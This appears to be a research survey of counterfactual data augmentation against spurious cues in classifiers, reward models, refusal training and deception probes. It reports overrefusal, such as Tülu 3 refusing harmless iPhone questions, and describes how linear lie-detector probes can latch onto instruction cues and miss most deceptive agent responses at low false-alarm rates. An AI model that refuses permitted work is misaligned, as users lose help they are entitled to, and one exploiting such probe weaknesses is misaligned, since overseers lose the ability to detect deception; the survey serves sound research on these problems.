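# Counterfactual data augmentation against spurious features in reward models, refusal training and deception probes

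## Spurious features, minimal pairs and what a general cure would require

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) changes a machine-learning model's training data to stop the model from relying on a misleading cue. Researchers copy existing training examples, edit one property in each copy, and add the copies to the data so that the property no longer predicts the right answer. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method under this name to weaken the associations between gender and occupation that language software picks up from text. Other researchers have since applied it to models that score chatbot answers, training that teaches chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and detectors that try to tell from a model's internal state whether it is lying. In all of these uses, the edits deal with cues that somebody thought of. It is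 much less clear whether the benefit extends to other cues, which is the main thing to establish before calling CDA a general cure.

### Core and spurious features

A core feature is the part of an input that should determine the label, such as the correctness of an answer or the harmfulness of a request. A spurious feature, or cue, predicts the label in the training data but should not determine it. Common examples are the length of an answer and a frightening word in a harmless question.

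*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces an error in Tülu 3, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, to its post-training data, which the developers released in full. Post-training turns a model that merely continues text into an assistant, usually by combining many separate datasets. One of Tülu 3's datasets, of about 11,000 prompts, teaches the model to push back when a user is wrong. About 250 of those prompts credit someone with an invention that wasn't theirs, for example by asking when James Watt invented the airplane, and the target response corrects the mistake. The finished model also rejects true attributions. If a user asks when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replies that Franklin did not invent it.

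Here the core feature is whether the attribution is true, and the cue is the form of the question. All 250 questions had a false premise, so a model could get every one right from the form alone. To check that the data caused the fault, Murray and colleagues trained models on varying numbers of false-invention questions and true ones with proper answers. Wrongful rejections fell both when the researchers removed false-invention questions and when they added true ones. The models still rejected more than 90% of false attributions.

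In Tülu 3, the later stages of preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some of these learned cues and weakened others, but generally did not remove them. Increasing model size did not reliably remove them either, as the versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all showed them.

Such cues arise because one person's plan shapes several properties of a dataset at once. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the curator's intent as a common cause of both the task and the persona that runs through every example, so a model trained on the dataset cannot separate the two. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) use the same idea to define "spurious" in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. An association is spurious if it comes from such a common cause, so that changing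 the property would not change whether the label applies.

The definition does not settle every case. For example, a longer answer may be better because it contains more, so it is unclear whether length is spurious. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) accept in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* that analysts have to judge which dependencies count as spurious in their own application. CDA requires the same judgement, since whoever chooses the edits must first decide what should not matter.

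### Two kinds of minimal pair

A minimal pair is two examples that differ in one intended respect and are otherwise as alike as possible. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) comes in two versions, depending on which feature the editor changes.

In a label-preserving pair the editor changes the cue and keeps the label. This is the original version. Given a dataset D of inputs x with labels y, and an edit g that alters only the cue, Lu and colleagues train on

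D ∪ { (g(x), y) : (x, y) ∈ D }.

Their standard example changes "he" to "she" in a sentence about a doctor who is running late. The pronoun still refers to the doctor, so the label stays the same. Each sentence now appears with both pronouns under the same label, so the pronoun's gender carries no information about the correct label.

In a label-changing pair, the editor changes the core feature, and the label changes with it. Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers to revise film reviews so that the opposite verdict applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. In one review, some of the "worst ever scenes in a sports movie" became some of the "wildest", and three stars out of ten became eight. The genre stayed the same, so it now occurs with both verdicts.

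Label-preserving edits work only on cues that someone has identified. Label-changing edits are very attractive because in principle they neutralise every property the editor leaves unchanged, including cues nobody has noticed. However, they require the editor to isolate the core feature, which is demanding because any property that changes along with it will still predict the label.

### Reward models, refusals and probes

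A reward model scores responses, and developers use the scores to train or judge other models. It learns from human comparisons. For a question Q and two answers A₁ and A₂, the model gives each answer a score r, and the standard Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference into the probability that a person prefers A₁:

P(A₁ ≻ A₂ | Q) = σ(r(Q, A₁) − r(Q, A₂)) = exp r(Q, A₁) / [exp r(Q, A₁) + exp r(Q, A₂)],

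where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1.39 gives 80%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Nothing in the formula separates the reasons for a preference from properties that merely accompany it. If people's preferred answers tend to be longer, a model can fit the data better by scoring long answers higher.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) trains reward models on both kinds of pair. For a label-changing pair, a language model rewrites an answer to make it worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and the reward model learns to prefer the original. A label-preserving pair could be an answer and a copy with the same content under extra headings, which the reward model learns to treat as a tie. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their quality edits also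 change some cues, since making an answer clearer tends to change its length.

Refusal training teaches a chatbot to decline harmful requests. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the objective as

L = α · Σ ℓ(harmful request, refusal) + (1 − α) · Σ ℓ(harmless request, helpful answer),

where ℓ is the training loss on one example and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between safety and helpfulness. The trouble is that harmful requests consist mostly of harmless words. A request for help with a fake testimonial video also contains "create a video" and "Can you help me". Xue and colleagues use the term refusal trigger for harmless wording from harmful training requests that a model has learned to refuse, and overrefusal for the refusal of harmless requests that follows.

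One of their label-changing pairs contrasts a request for instructions on breaking into an office filing cabinet and stealing documents with a request for instructions on opening the cabinet and retrieving documents legally. Both requests involve the same cabinet, office and documents, but the right response changes from refusing to helping. Rewording the harmless request to ask for a description of the procedure instead of an explanation of the steps gives a label-preserving pair.

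The remaining system is the linear probe, a classifier that reads a property from a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. For an activation vector h, it computes σ(w·h + b), and researchers fit the weights w and the offset b on labelled examples. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained one deception probe on contrasting instructions to be honest or to deceive. A probe trained this way could learn to detect the instruction instead of the deception, because both predict the label equally well.

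von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, offer a cleaner comparison. They put a true and a false answer about the 1969 Moon landing under the same prompt, which assigns the model the role of a conspiracy theorist. Truth changes and the prompt does not, so this is a label-changing pair. The same true answer under the conspiracy theorist's prompt and under an ordinary assistant's prompt makes a label-preserving one. The labels rest on a choice that others may dispute: von Klinski and colleagues count as a lie anything that contradicts what the default assistant would consistently say, even when the model is playing a part.

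They also built test sets in which a misleading cue accompanies the false answer instead of the true one. In one, the model must add 7 and 6 and answer in square brackets. The true answer is written "(13)", which breaks the formatting rule, and the false one "[11]", which follows it. A probe that has learned to detect obedience to instructions will rank the false answer above the true one.

Researchers usually report a probe's quality as AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means the ranking is inverted. A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most positive cases when its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999, and their probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of ordinary chat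 responses. But in *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that use tools, a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979 and caught only 18.9% of positive cases at a 1% false-alarm rate.

### Counterfactual invariance

What should an edited pair achieve? Veitch and colleagues give the formal answer. Let Z be the cue, and let X(z) be the text that would have resulted if the cue had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

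f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

apart from cases of probability zero. In words, changing only the cue never changes the output.

Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 fails a simple test of this kind. Murray and colleagues gave it variants of one correct sum, 20 times each. Haiku disputed the sum in all 20 runs when asked "Is 2+5=7?" and in none when asked "2+5=7?".

The simplest causal graph behind such failures has three nodes:

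label → text ← cue.

The label and the cue both affect the text, and neither causes the other. They are correlated because of how the data was collected, which may involve a common cause, such as the curator's intent, or selection. Veitch and colleagues imagine a set of film reviews that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If horror films attract that many only when they are excellent, the horror genre will predict a high rating in the dataset, though it does not make a film good.

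Under this graph, the output of an invariant predictor is independent of the cue among examples with the same label (f(X) ⊥ Z | Y). Researchers can measure that independence in ordinary data, whereas invariance itself concerns counterfactual versions of the texts, which nobody wrote. Independence is necessary for invariance but does not guarantee it. Edited pairs avoid this gap by approximating the missing texts. Veitch and colleagues see this as the advantage of edited pairs, but warn that good edits are hard to produce for language and that models may not generalize from them.

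They also prove that, under this graph, the invariant predictor that does best on the training data is also the best invariant predictor in a new setting where the link between label and cue is different. The proof assumes that the causal structure and the frequency of each label stay the same. The guarantee covers only the cue Z in the definition.

The graph suits refusal and probe data fairly well, since a curator typically decides what an example should be and then obtains the text. It suits reward models less well. A rater reads an answer and then forms a preference, so the text influences the label, as in the helpfulness votes on product reviews that Veitch and colleagues analyse separately. The direction of the arrow affects which statistical test fits the data, but not how pairs are edited.

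### A worked example

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how CDA can completely remove a predictor's reliance on one spurious cue while making it more vulnerable to another.

Suppose two labels are equally common. A core feature c agrees with the label 80% of the time and a cue s agrees 90% of the time, independently given the label. The best predictor adds their log-odds, with a weight of ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39 on c and ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.20 on s. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) derives the same division into a content term and a cue term for an idealised language model, and uses it to average a trained model's predictions over edited versions of the input instead of retraining the model.

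The best predictor gives s more weight than c, so it follows s even when the two disagree, and it is right 90% of the time. If s agrees with the label only 10% of the time in a new setting, the predictor's accuracy falls to 10%, although c is as informative as before.

CDA fixes this by adding a copy of every example with s flipped and the label kept. The cue then agrees with the label in 90% of the originals and 10% of the copies, or 50% overall, so its weight becomes ln 1 = 0. The predictor now follows c and is right 80% of the time whether or not s reverses, but its accuracy in the original setting falls by ten points. The balance also has to be exact. If only half the examples had copies, s would still agree with the label 63% of the time and would keep a weight of 0.55.

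Now suppose there is a second cue t that agrees with the label 85% of the time, again independently, and has a weight of about 1.73. Before any augmentation, no single weight exceeds the sum of the other two, so the best predictor is a majority vote of c, s and t, which is 94% accurate. If t reverses, c and s still keep accuracy at 76%. After augmentation has neutralised s alone, only c and t remain, and t decides every case because it has the larger weight. Accuracy is then 85%, or 15% if t reverses.

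| Edited copies in the training data | Weights on c, s, t | Accuracy in the original setting | If s reverses | If t reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39, 2.20, 1.73 | 94% | 71% | 76% |
| s flipped, label kept | 1.39, 0, 1.73 | 85% | 85% | 15% |
| All combinations of s and t, label kept | 1.39, 0, 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Label-changing copies would reach the bottom row in one step. If each copy flips c and the label but leaves s and t alone, each cue becomes equally common under both labels, even if nobody has identified either cue. In practice, edits rarely change c while leaving both s and t alone.

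Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, proves the general rule for linear models of this type. The model classifies an input correctly if the weight of the core feature, plus the weights of the remaining cues that point the right way, exceeds the total weight of the remaining cues that point the wrong way. Neutralising a cue that pointed the right way can therefore make the model misclassify an input it previously got right, but accuracy on the worst-off group of inputs never falls. In the example, that group consists of the inputs on which s and t both mislead, and the predictor gets them wrong before and after the edits to s. The edits don't have to cover every cue if the core feature outweighs all the remaining ones together. If t had agreed with the label only 75% of the time, its weight would have been 1.10, and c would have outweighed t once s was neutralised.

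Alavi finds the same pattern in deep networks that classify photographs of birds, where the background and a watermark both serve as cues. Edits that neutralised the background lowered accuracy on images with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, but the trade was good here because they raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Faulty edits are more dangerous, because an edit that accidentally changes the core feature but keeps the label teaches the model to ignore that feature. When 5% of the edited images showed a bird of the other class but kept the old label, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

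### Three grades of generalization

The weakest form of success is handling new examples made by the same edit. For Tülu 3, that would mean answering more true invention questions in the familiar form, about inventors who do not appear in the training data. Success at this level rules out plain memorisation. A test set made with the same editing script as the training data measures only this level of success.

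The middle grade is success when the same cue appears in new wordings or positions. For example, a user might ask in which year Franklin came up with the lightning rod, or ask it halfway through a long conversation. A learned cue can be narrow, and a repair could be just as narrow. In Murray and colleagues' experiments with Haiku 4.5, putting part of the sum in brackets, as in "Is (2+5)=7?", cut the rate of false denials from 100% to zero.

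To count as a general cure, CDA would have to reach the highest grade, which concerns cues that nobody edited. Tülu 3 also refuses harmless questions about the iPhone 13, after post-training on several refusals to give technical details of that phone. There is no obvious reason why true invention questions should reduce those refusals. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* that the usual evaluations mainly confirm that a model avoids specific known shortcuts, and that removing those can push it towards unknown ones. Alavi tested for this directly with a cat and dog classifier and eight artificial cues. After edits that covered four of the cues, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on images where only the other four were misleading. It fell significantly on 11 of the 15 groups of such images and improved on none.

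## Swapping demographic words, from word lists to reinforcement learning

Researchers first used CDA on coreference resolution, the task of working out which words refer to the same person or thing. In "The doctor ran because he is late", a program has to link "he" to "the doctor". Programs learn this from annotated text, and the usual corpus, OntoNotes, makes gender a useful cue. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, found that over 80% of the entities that go with a gendered pronoun in OntoNotes are male, and that male mentions are more than twice as likely to include a job title. They proposed training on a second copy of the corpus with the genders swapped. Lu and colleagues independently published the same idea a few months later and also tried it on language models.

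### The 2018 algorithm

The method starts from a hand-picked dictionary of 124 word pairs, such as he/she, king/queen and actor/actress. In the simplest version, which Lu and colleagues call naive, a program replaces every listed word with its partner to make the edited copies.

The naive swap makes mistakes, so a second version adds two rules. The first uses part-of-speech tags to choose whether "her" becomes "him", as in "I saw her", or "his", as in "her car". The second leaves a gendered word unchanged if the coreference annotations show that it refers to the same person as a proper name, which prevents "Queen Elizabeth" from becoming "King Elizabeth".

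To measure bias, Lu and colleagues wrote 20 templates such as "The [occupation] ate because he was hungry". For each occupation o, they compared the score s that a program gives to the link between pronoun and occupation when the pronoun is "he" and when it is "she":

bias(o) = average over templates t of [ s(t, o, he) − s(t, o, she) ].

The overall figure is the average absolute value of bias(o) across occupations. For language models, the score is the log-probability of the occupation after openings such as "He is a" and "She is a".

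They compared CDA with an older remedy, embedding debiasing. Word embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model, and debiasing removes from each gender-neutral word's embedding the component that separates male from female words.

| Model | Treatment | Measured bias | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference program with fixed embeddings | None | 3.00 | F1 67.2 |
| | CDA with grammar rules | 1.03 | F1 67.4 |
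| | Embedding debiasing | 2.03 | F1 67.1 |
| | Both | 0.51 | F1 67.1 |
| Coreference program with trainable embeddings | None | 2.95 | F1 69.1 |
| | CDA with grammar rules | 0.93 | F1 69.0 |
| | CDA, plus embedding debiasing after training | 2.03, now favouring women | F1 66.1 |
| Language model | None | 0.054 | Perplexity 83.4 |
| | CDA with grammar rules | 0.029 | Perplexity 84.0 |
| | CDA with the naive swap | 0.008 | Perplexity 83.6 |

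F1 combines the share of a program's links that are correct with the share of correct links that it finds, so higher is better. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better. CDA removed about two thirds of the measured bias in both coreference programs with almost no loss of accuracy. Without CDA, bias grew during training as the models fitted the data more closely, as one would expect if the biased cue helps predict the labels.

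The naive swap did best on the language model, but Lu and colleagues had used the same swap to build the test, so this is the weakest grade of success, on new examples of the same edit. Zhao and colleagues used a somewhat harder test, WinoBias, with 3,160 sentences that researchers wrote for the purpose. On the sentences that require knowledge of the world, a neural program's F1 was 27.2 points higher when the right answer matched a stereotype than when it went against one. Swapping, debiased embeddings and placeholders for names together reduced the gap to 2.1 points. Swapping probably accounted for most of the reduction. In the development data, placeholders alone reduced the gap from 26.6 to 21.3 points, and adding the swap reduced it to 5.9.

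### Pairing names

Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) noticed in *It's All in the Name* that the rule protecting names can backfire. If a text calls Tom a powerful executive and then refers to him as "he", the rule does not change "he" in the copy, so the training data contains the male executive twice.

Their solution is to swap the names too. They took the 2,500 most frequent male and 2,500 most frequent female first names from United States Social Security records and paired them so that partners were as close as possible in both frequency and gender-specificity. Matching on frequency alone could pair John with Taylor, which both men and women are named, so the swap would often fail to change the gender. If only gender-specificity were matched, James could be paired with Sybil, a rare name that would then appear mostly in contexts that used to be male.

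Counterfactual data substitution swaps the demographic words in each document with probability one half and keeps only one version, rather than adding a swapped copy. Adding copies gives a corpus unnatural statistics, since nearly every word occurs an even number of times. Substitution keeps the corpus the same size and still makes the cue uninformative on average.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested these changes on word embeddings trained on news text and on Wikipedia. One of their measures is an effect size that compares how strongly male and female words are associated with mathematics as opposed to art. In the news embeddings, it was 1.32 without treatment, 0.67 after naive CDA and 1.16 after CDA with the rule that protects names. Substitution with paired names brought it to −0.19, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the Wikipedia embeddings, the same treatment only reduced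 it from 1.64 to 1.05.

CDA also did less damage than embedding debiasing. An embedding should still support legitimate gender analogies, such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece". On the news text, the best version of embedding debiasing raised the error rate on these analogies from 9.3% to 27.1%, while CDA and substitution lowered it.

### Languages with grammatical gender

In Spanish, changing the gender of a noun can require changing other words too. "El ingeniero experto" (the skilled engineer) becomes "la ingeniera experta", with a new article and adjective ending. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues, 2019) therefore splits the edit into four steps. Software analyses the grammar of the sentence, changes the gender of one noun that denotes a person, infers which other words must change,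 and then produces their new forms.

The third step uses a probability model over the grammatical tags m of all the words, given the sentence's dependency tree T and the parts of speech p:

Pr(m | T, p) ∝ ∏ φᵢ(mᵢ) · ψ(mᵢ, mⱼ | pᵢ, pⱼ, ℓ).

The product runs over the grammatical links in the tree, each joining a word i to a word j by a relation ℓ. The factor ψ is large when linked words agree as that relation requires, and φ is large when a word keeps its original tag. The most probable tags therefore restore agreement with as few changes as possible. This method produced the right word forms about 90% of the time in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew. It handles "an engineer and a writer" poorly, because two nouns joined by "and" can normally differ in gender and the model has no information that they refer to the same man.

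Zmigrod and colleagues then trained language models on Wikipedia text in four languages and compared the probability of masculine and feminine phrases. Their edits reduced stereotyping by an average factor of 2.5, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. Their log-probabilities for one Spanish phrase show the advantage over naive swapping. Before augmentation, "el ingeniero bueno" (the good engineer) was about 41 times as likely as its feminine counterpart. Their method reduced this ratio to about 7, while naive swapping left it at about 47. Naive swapping also made the ungrammatical "el ingeniera bueno" twice as likely as the correct masculine phrase.

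### Nonsense swaps and learned rewriters

Word swaps can also produce nonsense in English. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, ran the name-pairing method on a set of biographies. It turned a woman's "Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" into "Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". In another biography, it changed Laura to Anthony but left "teaching herself" to program unchanged, because "herself" was missing from the dictionary. Hall Maudslay and colleagues point to other weaknesses of lists. Pairing "manager" with "manageress" treats "manager" as male, though the word is now gender-neutral, and words such as "uterus" have no partner. Strict pairs also leave out non-binary people.

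Later researchers replaced the dictionary with a model that rewrites the whole passage. For *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (Qian, Ross and colleagues, 2022), annotators rewrote 98,583 snippets to change someone's gender, race or age, and a language model learned from their rewrites to do the same. Given a passage about Queen Victoria and told to make her a man, it writes about King Victor and changes the pronouns. The result is fluent but false, and Qian and colleagues accept that such edits do not preserve all facts. They report that models trained on rewritten text were generally fairer and no worse at ordinary tasks. One of their fairness measures is the share of predictions that change when the same rewriter edits the test inputs, so this measure has the same limitation as the 2018 templates.

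The gains from a learned rewriter can be small. Tokpo and Calders built one for gender that changed the apparent gender of 99.0% of the biographies, compared with 98.7% for the dictionary with paired names. On a set of internet comments, the figures were 76.3% and 75.7%. The rewriter's text was more fluent than the dictionary's on the comments, but only barely on the biographies.

### Bias in words outside the list

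Even a perfect swap changes only the words that it targets. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined what such a change leaves behind, though it studied embedding debiasing rather than CDA. After debiasing, "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which also carry a female stereotype. When an algorithm sorted the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias into two clusters, the clusters matched the old male and female groups with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. Gonen and Goldberg worry that a program that screens job applications could learn to favour men from such words without ever seeing a gendered one.

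Hall Maudslay and colleagues ran similar tests on CDA and found that the ordinary version did not solve the problem. Pairing names helped, making the clusters 49% less pure on average across the two corpora. But on Wikipedia, a classifier trained on 1,000 of the most biased words could recover the former gender association of 88.9% of the others, compared with about 50% by guessing. Some of the remaining clustering may be legitimate, since words like "engineer" and "car" both have male associations but would belong together without them.

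*Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (Dawkins, 2021) tests for the same hidden bias in a coreference program's answers, rather than in embeddings. The test sentences contain no gendered words, as in "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful." A program is biased if it resolves "they" more accurately when the beautiful person is the nurse than when it is the doctor. This is a good test of whether the effect of swapping extends to other words, because the swaps in the training data left adjectives and occupations unchanged.

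With ordinary embeddings, swapping cut the hidden gap from 17.4 to 6.4 percentage points. It therefore weakened an association that nobody had edited, presumably because the link between "beautiful" and "nurse" runs partly through "she". But of the five kinds of embedding that Dawkins tried, swapping substantially reduced the hidden gap in only three. It hardly changed the gap in the fourth and nearly doubled it in the fifth, from 14.3 to 27.0 points. In that last case, accuracy rose on the stereotyped sentences and stayed almost the same on the others. This set-up had the largest hidden gap of all ten, but the smallest gap on the explicit WinoBias test, at 2.1 points.

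### When the answer should change

Swapping a demographic word while keeping the label assumes that the word should not affect the label. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, give a clear example where this holds. A classifier for toxic comments gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic, and "Some people are straight" 2%. But "That's so gay" is an insult in a way that "That's so straight" is not, so a swapped copy that kept the label would train the classifier on a wrong label. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals.

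Garg and colleagues compared ordinary augmentation with a penalty on the difference between a model's outputs for the two versions. If J is the usual training loss, g the model's raw score and x′ a randomly chosen swap of x, the objective is

Σ J(x) + λ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|,

where λ sets how strongly the model must treat the two alike. They credit this penalty with making predictions more equal, along with a cruder method that replaces every identity word with one placeholder, but not ordinary augmentation. To avoid the asymmetric cases, one variant applies the penalty only to non-toxic comments, where they expected fewer of them. That is a rule of thumb rather than a judgement about each pair.

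### From labels to rewards

A chatbot's open-ended answer has no fixed label to copy. Two good answers can differ in every sentence, so it is less obvious what a model should keep the same when the user's race or gender changes. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), a team mostly from Meta, approached this problem in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* through the scores a reward model gives to the answers.

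The team built 2,582 pairs of prompts from four public collections. The prompts in a pair differ only in whether they describe someone as black or white, or female or male. One language model wrote the variants, and another labelled each pair, following a policy the team had developed with domain experts.

| Label | Pairs | Desired behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Same advice, depth and tone | Cooking instructions |
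| Dependent | 379 | Use the demographic detail | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | Either approach is acceptable | Advice before a blind date |

An invariant pair corresponds to a label-preserving pair. In a dependent pair, the demographic detail is part of the core feature, for example when it changes a health risk.

Demir and colleagues first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 10,000 conversations that mention no people. They then trained it on the invariant pairs with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model writes 16 answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely.

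The answers earned higher rewards as training went on, and the gaps between groups widened. Ordinary GRPO ended with the largest gap of any method on DiscrimEval, a benchmark of yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. It also had the lowest accuracy on questions that call for equal treatment. Three language-model judges scored it below the alternatives on keeping the same substance, assuming the same ability, keeping a neutral tone and avoiding unsolicited remarks about identity. When a user asked how to help a black grandmother choose a Medicare plan, the trained model replied that this required culturally competent support, but it didn't say this for a white grandmother.

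The reward model is part of the cause. Demir and colleagues scored identical answers under both prompts of a pair, using only answers that contained no demographic words to swap. The white version of the prompt earned the higher reward in 69.0% of comparisons, and the male version in 73.8%, with an average advantage of about 0.24 points in both cases. A constant advantage for one prompt has no effect on GRPO, which compares answers only within the same prompt. But answers written for the white prompt scored 0.33 points higher under the white prompt than under the black one, while answers written for the black prompt scored only 0.15 points higher. Half of that difference, about 0.09 points, is a bonus for fitting the group named in the prompt. For gender, the bonus is about 0.15. GRPO does not cancel this bonus, so the model learns to tailor its answers to that group.

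### Four training objectives

Let x and x′ be the two prompts, y and y′ the answers to them, and r the reward.

Response matching penalises differences between the model's next-word probabilities under x and under x′, including harmless differences such as a change of pronoun.

Reward symmetrization scores each answer under both prompts and uses the average, ½[r(x, y) + r(x′, τ(y))]. The function τ is a word swap much like the one from 2018, with rules for "her" and a list of exceptions such as "Black Friday". It still cannot change names. Averaging can also favor a less even-handed answer. An answer with rewards of 10 and 2 averages 6, so it beats an answer with two rewards of 5.

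Reward expectation matching compares the two sets of answers by their average rewards. If μ is the expected reward of answers to x, and μ′ that of answers to x′, the objective is to minimise

L = ½(μ − μ′)².

In practice the method adjusts the reward of each sampled answer. For answer i to prompt x, the training reward is

r̂ᵢ − α(m₋ᵢ − m′)(rᵢ − m₋ᵢ).

Here r̂ᵢ is the usual GRPO reward, rᵢ the raw reward, m₋ᵢ the average raw reward of the other answers to x, and m′ the average for x′. Leaving answer i out of its own group's average keeps the estimate unbiased. The constant α sets the strength of the correction, and Demir and colleagues used 0.1. Suppose the other answers to x average 6 and the answers to x′ average 4. An answer to x with a reward of 8 then loses 0.1 × (8 − 6) × (6 − 4) = 0.4 points. By the same formula with x and x′ swapped, an answer to x′ that beats the others in its group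 by 2 points gains 0.4. The correction pushes the higher group average down and the lower one up, while the ordinary reward still favours good answers in both groups.

μ and μ′ have no common scale, because the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same question. Adding 3 points to every answer's score under the female prompt would leave every predicted preference unchanged but would open a 3-point gap between μ and μ′. The objective would then penalize a gap that has nothing to do with the quality of the answers.

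Transformed reward expectation matching avoids this by making each comparison under one prompt:

L = ½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])².

Under the female prompt, for example, it compares the average for answers the model wrote for a woman with the average for answers it wrote for a man, after τ has changed "he" to "she" and so on. Any constant specific to the female prompt is in both averages, so it cancels.

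### What the objectives achieved

All four objectives reached about the same reward as ordinary GRPO on prompts that mention no people, so they did little harm to general quality. The judges scored the transformed version highest. Its answers about the two grandmothers were nearly interchangeable, and its remaining faults were mostly needless remarks such as "male or female".

The design of the other objectives explains how they failed. Response matching did well on multiple-choice benchmarks but poorly on open-ended answers, because the two answers begin alike and then diverge. Reward symmetrization left in whole paragraphs of commentary about identity, possibly because the reward model scores such commentary highly under both prompts. One model trained this way explained mortgages neutrally to a man, but told a woman that fixed rates were safer for her because women face career interruptions.

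Demir and colleagues describe their initial model as even-handed and unhelpful. Bias grew as the model became more helpful, and every objective only slowed that growth. Even with the transformed version, answers written for a group scored 0.41 to 0.97 points higher under that group's prompt than answers written for the other group and then converted.

The judges' scores are also noisy. Each judge saw one answer at a time and had to imagine what the model would have written for the other group. On the invariant pairs, their agreement beyond chance was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect. The choice of benchmark also matters, since ordinary GRPO looked unbiased on BBQ, a well-known multiple-choice test. Because the training pairs cover only black/white and female/male contrasts, the team restricted every benchmark to the same groups. The results therefore show some transfer to new prompts and question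 types, but they don't test transfer to cues outside the training pairs.

Demir and colleagues ran a second round of training on a mixture of prompts to study dependent pairs, where the answer ought to differ. They applied reward symmetrization or the transformed objective only to the invariant pairs and used the ordinary reward for everything else. The judges' scores on the dependent pairs fell under ordinary GRPO but stayed near their starting level under both alternatives, so the models trained with those alternatives still used demographic information where it helped. Answers to the agnostic pairs improved, whether the judges scored them for sameness or for tailoring.

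The selective approach had drawbacks. On multiple-choice questions that call for different treatment, for example because the law draws a distinction, the model trained with the transformed objective was less accurate than the other two. In this mixed training, the DiscrimEval gap also grew to the same size under all three methods, so the objectives' earlier protection on that benchmark disappeared.

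## Minimal edits to film reviews and inference sentences, and why the gains were limited

Swapping demographic words deals only with cues that someone has listed, whereas edits that change the label should also neutralise cues that nobody has noticed. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on two standard text classification tasks, judging whether a film review is positive and judging how two sentences are related (natural language inference). Most of the tests used BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019 that are much smaller than current ones, so the exact numbers may not carry over to newer systems.

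### Collecting the edits

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves the matter open (neutral). The usual dataset, SNLI, has about 570,000 pairs. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses to fit descriptions of scenes. An easy way to write a contradiction is to negate the premise, so words such as "nobody" became cues for that label. A classifier that sees only the hypotheses can get 69% of the labels right, compared with about 35% for always giving the most common label.

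Kaushik and colleagues hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to edit 2,440 film reviews and about 2,500 SNLI pairs. For SNLI, workers changed only the premise or only the hypothesis to fit each of the two other labels. With the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall", a worker changed the hypothesis "Students are indoors" to "Students are on the soccer field", turning entailment into contradiction. Other workers checked the labels of the edited pairs. Each edit cost $0.65, and the whole project cost about $10,800.

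The two workers who edited each review mostly changed different words. Only about a quarter of the positions that either worker changed were changed by both, and just 16% in the longest reviews. There are usually several ways to reverse a review's verdict, and a single edit uses only some of them.

### Results inside and outside the original data

The table shows accuracy on original and edited reviews for BERT and for a linear classifier that weighs individual words.

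| Training reviews | Linear: original | Linear: edited | BERT: original | BERT: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 edited | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19,000 original | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
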